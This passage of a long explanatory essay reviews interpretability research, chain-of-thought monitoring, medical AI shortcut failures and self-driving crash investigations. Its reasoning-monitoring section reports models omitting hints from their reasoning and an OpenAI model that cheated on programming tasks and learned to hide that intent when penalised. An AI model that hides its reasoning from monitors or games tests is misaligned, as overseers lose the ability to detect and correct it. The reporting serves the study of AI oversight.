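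The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older network with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since gone back to that network and estimates from a random sample of 500 neurons that about 70% have one main meaning. This is a fairer comparison because the network is the same. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Separating these causes would require scoring the new explanations by the old method.

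Cammarata acknowledges that his results depend heavily on how strong an activation must be to count. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more jobs if weak activations count. When he considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons he examined closely were free of arbitrary mixtures of jobs, though his samples were small. His tool can also overcount jobs. It looked only at the preceding text, so it listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says he included an overall figure because early readers felt lost without one.

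### Can a description predict the neuron?

A description that people can use to predict new cases is harder to dismiss as a story made up afterwards. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They used another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a description of each one they studied.

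A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a random passage is unlikely to match the description. A harder test replaced the neuron's activations with ones guessed from the description. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage that switching the neuron off did to the language model's predictions. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). This is a demanding test, because a description of a coincidence in the existing text shouldn't help anyone write a better example.

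Most of the descriptions concern strong activations, so Tigges and colleagues checked how much the weak ones matter. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for understanding ordinary behaviour, but less so for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, switching off the weak activations would barely change its average loss, even if the dangerous behaviour depended entirely on them.

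They also found that most neurons had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. But they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Someone checking a neuron on a modest sample of text could easily miss such a role.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the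 output at the same time.

Shone and Dunlap then tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also helped to show that most of the methods tried for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge of hacking seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A company that relied on a low test score after unlearning could therefore wrongly believe the knowledge was gone.

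### Meaning in combinations

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the original essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

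His other objection is that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, neurons could do something together that their separate meanings don't reveal. In a deliberately silly example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron means would not show this, and there are too many combinations to check easily. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a circuit may involve dozens of neurons.

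Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain makes others easier to explain. It narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as a solved crossword clue gives letters for others. This may well be right, but he calls the strongest version of the claim, that such work is most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. Explaining neurons also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between words. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technical chief, expects researchers to need a different tool for each part of a model, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

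The choice of test texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), argues that a theory should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation of a neuron should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Deployed models fail on unusual inputs, so a description that works only on ordinary text would be of little help where an operator most needs it.

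OpenAI employees were much more enthusiastic, and one compared the essay's publication to a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI was not neutral, though. It had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire also has an interest in the claim that networks are readable. The technical paper is better evidence than the praise or the essay. Its more modest claim, that neurons are useful units to study, now looks well supported.

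### Reading what the model writes

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. If that text accurately showed how a model reached its answer, a developer could check the text instead of the model's activations.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by giving the model a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A doctor who read the reasoning behind a model's diagnosis might never learn that the model had adopted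 the referring doctor's guess.

This test may be too pessimistic about more serious misbehaviour. A model can follow a hint without writing out its reasoning, but it may be unable to carry out a long, difficult plan without writing down intermediate steps. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They recommended monitoring written reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so may not last.

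A monitor also needs only enough information in the reasoning to detect the misbehaviour in question, even if the reasoning is not completely faithful. This property of the reasoning is called monitorability. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

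A developer can lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning while trying to improve the model. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen. A detection rate measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for the next, and anyone who relies on written reasoning has to measure the rate again after each round of training. Internal tools could provide a second check, since a probe may find a representation of something the written reasoning omits, though probes can also be wrong.

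### Should safety depend on reading networks?

In a 2025 essay, Amodei called for something like a brain scan for AI, which would let developers check a finished model for deception, attempts to gain power and other faults before release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei thinks very powerful systems may arrive before the tools are ready, so he wants companies to put more effort into interpretability and governments to help give that work more time.

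Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that this approach is misguided. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they point to years of work with few practical results, and to DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. They also doubt that the goal is achievable in principle. A large model is useful because it has absorbed many details and exceptions, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave most of them out. Just as meteorologists predict storms without following each molecule, Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study the patterns that large groups of neurons form together, and find and control concepts such as honesty at that level.

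Cammarata's results weaken the first half of their argument more than the second. Short descriptions of neurons seem to work better than almost anyone expected in 2025, but there are a great many neurons. A person reading one description a minute would need 640 eight-hour days to finish those for GPT-2 XL, and current models are far larger. AI agents could do the reading, but the developer would then have to trust their summary of a system she can't check herself.

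Nanda takes a position between the two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current approach, internal or behavioural, is likely to show with high confidence that an advanced model isn't deceiving its developers. Tools miss things, so failing to find a deceptive circuit doesn't prove there isn't one. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of protection among several.

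A second layer of checks helps only when it catches faults that the first one misses. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous faults and an internal tool misses 50%, the two together would miss 10% if their misses are independent. They would still miss 20% if the internal tool catches only faults that the tests also catch. The AuditBench results suggest that the overlap varies from fault to fault.

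## Observed performance of medical AI in hospitals

Hospitals eventually learn which patients were ill, so medicine has better evidence than most fields on whether neural networks that nobody fully understands fail in use. Early findings on chest X-rays were discouraging. More recently, a large randomised trial of breast screening had good results, although nobody could explain in detail how the network it tested recognises a tumour.

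### Metal markers on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and from a third source, a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

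A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But a program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the first test, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. If someone picks one patient with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and the program ranks them correctly. In another 25% of cases, both come from the same hospital and the program has to guess. It guesses correctly half the time, which brings its total to about 86%.

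The network could easily have done something similar. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A heat map of the image regions that influenced it most showed that it used the metal token technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was hardly necessary, though, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

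Even training and testing within one hospital may not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers had to go through the images by hand to find out how the network could tell them apart. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

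To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues selected training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the rates at the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
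| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it performed on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

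The original network probably did not get worse when it moved to a new hospital, though people often cite the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 as evidence that it did. When the researchers tested it on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. The 0.931 score overstated how well it could tell ill patients from healthy ones within a single hospital, which is what a doctor needs it to do.

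### The same mistake with COVID-19

When COVID-19 arrived, researchers had few X-rays of the disease and collected them from any source they could find. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated the kind of dataset used for several published detectors. The 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly.

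Networks trained on this dataset did very well on images held back from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues in three ways:

- They made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image.
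- They trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The generators altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the borders.
- They edited X-rays by hand. In one negative X-ray, substituting the side marker from a positive one multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Only about 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

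In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700. Patients' shoulders happened to be higher in the positive images.

Networks trained on the better-matched Valencia images, where positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did much worse on the other dataset. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network wasn't the cause.

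Testing at another hospital exposed these faults, but it can't expose a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could score well by relying on sex, without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is much easier to see than the collapse. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

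None of this shows that shortcuts harmed patients. In the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on “shortcuts”* (2021), DeGrave says clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

Later work suggests that the problem is widespread but depends heavily on how people collect the data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray models, and notes that adding data doesn't necessarily help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks to detect particular shortcuts. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular dataset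 compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. The networks checked only for those two cues, so the three datasets could still contain others, such as side markers.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* that networks for X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans also used demographic shortcuts, such as a patient's age or race. The researchers could correct for these shortcuts within the original dataset, but the corrected networks often weren't fairer at new hospitals. The networks that were fairest at new hospitals tended to be those whose activations contained the least demographic information. Developers can measure that information with a probe, so in this case examining a network's internals helps predict how fair it will be elsewhere.

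### A simple formula that failed

Poor validation can also cause a model with no hidden representations to fail. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert for 18% of all patients, so staff had many false alarms to check.

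*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, which is not a neural network. Such a model adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small to stop the model from fitting chance patterns. Anyone who had the weights could have seen how the model made its predictions, but Epic kept them secret.

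The Epic Sepsis Model had plenty of data, since Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It likely failed for more ordinary reasons. One input was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. Epic also defined sepsis by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

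Publishing the sepsis model's formula might have exposed the antibiotics problem sooner. But a hospital could also have found that the model worked badly by testing it on its own patients, though the results would have varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs in outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

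The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first. Each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that the new one performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The added complexity may not explain the improvement, since Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and the way it trained the model. Even so, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

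An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The 2026 study suggests that at least large hospital systems with their own data scientists can do so. They needed the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, and didn't have to understand its trees. However, many hospitals haven't acted on such results. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

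### Recalls and adverse events

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched recall records for the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement, 44 to delays or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that took the same regulatory route.

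Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and year of clearance. Among recalled devices, 77.7% of those from established public companies lacked validation, compared with 96.9% of those from smaller public companies and 40% of those from private companies.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those with no information on whether one was done. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which describes the same devices, found reported clinical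 studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%), compared with 57% of the rest.

The link between missing validation and recalls became much weaker when Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Missing validation may well lead to recalls, but 43 recalled devices are too few to establish this.

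Only 77 of the 903 devices appeared in adverse event reports to the FDA or in manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries. Software faults affected 38 devices, problems with how people used the device affected 31, and wrong or unexpected output affected 26. A device could have more than one kind of problem. Usage problems were the most common kind among the recalled devices. Devices with these problems had roughly three times the risk of recall, though this estimate is also very uncertain.

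These counts do not show how often poorly understood networks failed, because many of the recalls may have had little to do with a network. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner that contains a network can also have a loose part, and a faulty sensor can cause a measurement error. Neither study examined any device's internal representations.

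The counts could also be far too low. If a network and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the radiologist doesn't know there is an error to report. The cancer may be found a year later, and few people would then think to blame the software. To find such cases, researchers have to follow everyone who was screened, including those whose results were normal.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

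The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson.

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network. Transpara's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

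| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) summarises. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

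The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Screening may have missed these cancers. The trial was designed to check that AI did not raise their number by 20% or more. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI (about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed the test narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, which claims more than the trial showed.

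The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers but only about 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have appeared later, and some may never have caused symptoms. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity but leads to unnecessary treatment. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Following the women for longer would show whether the panel is right.

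Even with these reservations, MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can use a poorly understood network safely. If the network had relied on a shortcut that made it miss many cancers, there should have been more interval cancers, and there were not. However, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the evidence is for the network and radiologists together.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

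Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has always used some treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both drugs, because experience and trials showed that patients benefited.

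London adds that trusting explanations can be dangerous, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, since irregular heartbeats were known to predict death. The reasoning was clear and plausible, but a randomised trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths. London thinks that if a hospital rejects an accurate network in favour of a less accurate model that it can explain, patients will get worse care. He would instead require good evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and would restrict it to that task.

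The main objection to relying on a trial is that it covers only the population, equipment and software version it tested. MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a network's inputs can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, and its maker can replace the network with an update. Drugs can also work differently in different people, but doctors know a good deal about which differences between people matter. Nobody has comparable knowledge about what matters for a network, though the brand of scanner turned out to matter at Mount Sinai.

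Software updates can change an AI system's performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) tested two versions of Transpara on past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the share of these cancers whose mammograms only one radiologist would read falls from 12.9% to 6.5%. The two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers, 45.0% and 44.5%.

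This update seems to have been an improvement, but the trial alone couldn't have shown that. As D'Amour's 50 image classifiers showed, retraining can change a network's weaknesses without changing its headline score. But the Norwegian study shows an advantage that software has over drugs. Researchers can test a new version on thousands of stored images with known outcomes, while they have to test a new drug on new patients. Tests on stored images can catch a bad update before it reaches a clinic, though they can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

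London's argument is therefore strongest when a hospital uses a network under the conditions of a good trial and keeps checking its results. It is weaker when conditions have changed, because someone then has to judge whether the old evidence still applies, and knowing how the network works would help. For example, if a hospital in Indiana knew that a network was relying on New York's metal tokens, it could reject the network without a trial.

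### Explanations at the bedside

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on the explanations shown to doctors with each result, usually a heat map over the image. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the result, but not what the network detected there. If the map highlights part of a lung, the doctor may assume that the network detected the cloudy patch she can see, when it may have responded to something else in the same place. She then trusts the result more, whether or not it is right.

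In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps showing which parts of an image an AI model relied on helped 457 US clinicians notice its errors. The clinicians diagnosed written cases with chest X-rays and were 73% accurate without AI. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model, which for example diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. When heat maps showed this model relying on irrelevant parts of the image, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance. Most clinicians apparently didn't recognise these heat maps as a sign that the model was unreliable.

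DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanation tools should be a prerequisite for using such networks in clinics. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view of Ghassemi and colleagues, who object mainly to explanations of individual decisions and accept that the same tools can help developers audit a model. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps in that way, to form a suspicion about side markers that they could then test by editing X-rays. A doctor who has only one patient's heat map can't do the same. Joseph Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told the University of Washington that a network may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when someone looks at many.

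## Accident and incident reports

Like a doctor with one patient's heat map, an accident investigator usually has a single case to explain, but the investigator may have far more records of it. How much the investigator can learn from those records about why a system acted depends largely on how its engineers built it.

### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman named Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators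 had the system's log, a replay of the sensor readings, and video of the road and the operator.

Uber's system first detected an object with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It then labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted the object's path, and planned the car's speed and steering. The log recorded the label and the predicted path each time they changed.

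| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
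| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

A correct prediction, even quite late, would probably have let the car stop in time. Within the system's braking limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the system first applied the label "bicycle", and about 22 metres away when it recognised an emergency. Uber had also programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. It relied on the operator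 to step in. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The labelled steps let investigators find the point where the system lost the information it needed, but they learned less about how it classified objects. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers, but the log doesn't show why the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

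Someone who understood the labelling step better might have foreseen that it would mislabel a person pushing a bicycle, but a test on a closed road with a volunteer and a bicycle could also have revealed this. Uber's engineers had designed the rule that discarded past positions, so they could have reconsidered it at any time without interpretability research. They changed it after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but the company made this claim after studying the crash in detail.

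Volvo had fitted the car with a simpler safeguard, automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

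Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if every trip had been an independent test of the same software and none had failed, the 3/n formula would rule out only failure rates above 6 in 100,000 trips. Few of those trips can have included someone pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark.

### Stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but then drove on while children could still have been crossing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

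Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car on. The company's engineers noticed in October that such events had become more common and traced them to the combination of the feature and the new predictions. By 17 November Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

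As in Tempe, a specific diagnosis was possible because the system had named parts. But Waymo's filing doesn't explain why the new predictor treated a bus loading children as one that a waiting car might be holding up, and the form's separate field for the cause is blank. The engineers could repair the fault without knowing this. They changed the priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus now ranks above getting out of the way.

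The repair didn't end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Video from the bus and the record of that exchange explain most of what happened without any examination of a network's activations, but they don't explain why the system needed to send the question. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, vehicle-safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

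In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had fixed the defect, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The original diagnosis may well have been correct, but finding one reason why a car passes school buses doesn't rule out others.

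### Investigating a network without labelled steps

Some developers prefer an end-to-end network, a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. If such a network had controlled the car in Tempe, the video and the record of the car's movements would have survived, but the log would have had no entry reading "bicycle, not moving".

If the company had kept the exact weights and sensor recordings, investigators could still rerun the network on the same scene, which they cannot do with a human driver. They could also edit the scene, for example by removing the bicycle or moving the pedestrian to a crosswalk. If the network then braked, they would know that the edit had affected its decision. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays.

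Investigators would find it harder to establish which internal step failed. A probe might show that the activations contained the pedestrian's position and direction, but not whether the network used them to decide when to brake. Beckmann and colleagues could distinguish information the taxi network contained from information it used because they knew the correct map, which investigators of a crash on a street at night would not have. A developer can train an end-to-end network to label nearby objects as well as drive. This would restore something like Uber's log, but someone would then have to show that the driving depends on those labels.

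Investigators might therefore find scenes in which the network fails to brake, but no rule that explains the failures. The developer could add such scenes to the training data, retrain the network, and check that it now brakes in them. The developer would need further tests to find out whether it would brake for a person pushing a shopping trolley. With Uber's system, by contrast, an engineer could work out that keeping past positions would help with any object whose label kept changing.

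### The flattering update

Language models have no labelled steps between the prompt and the answer, apart from any reasoning they write out, which may not reflect how they reached the answer. Published investigations of their faults have mostly examined how developers trained them.

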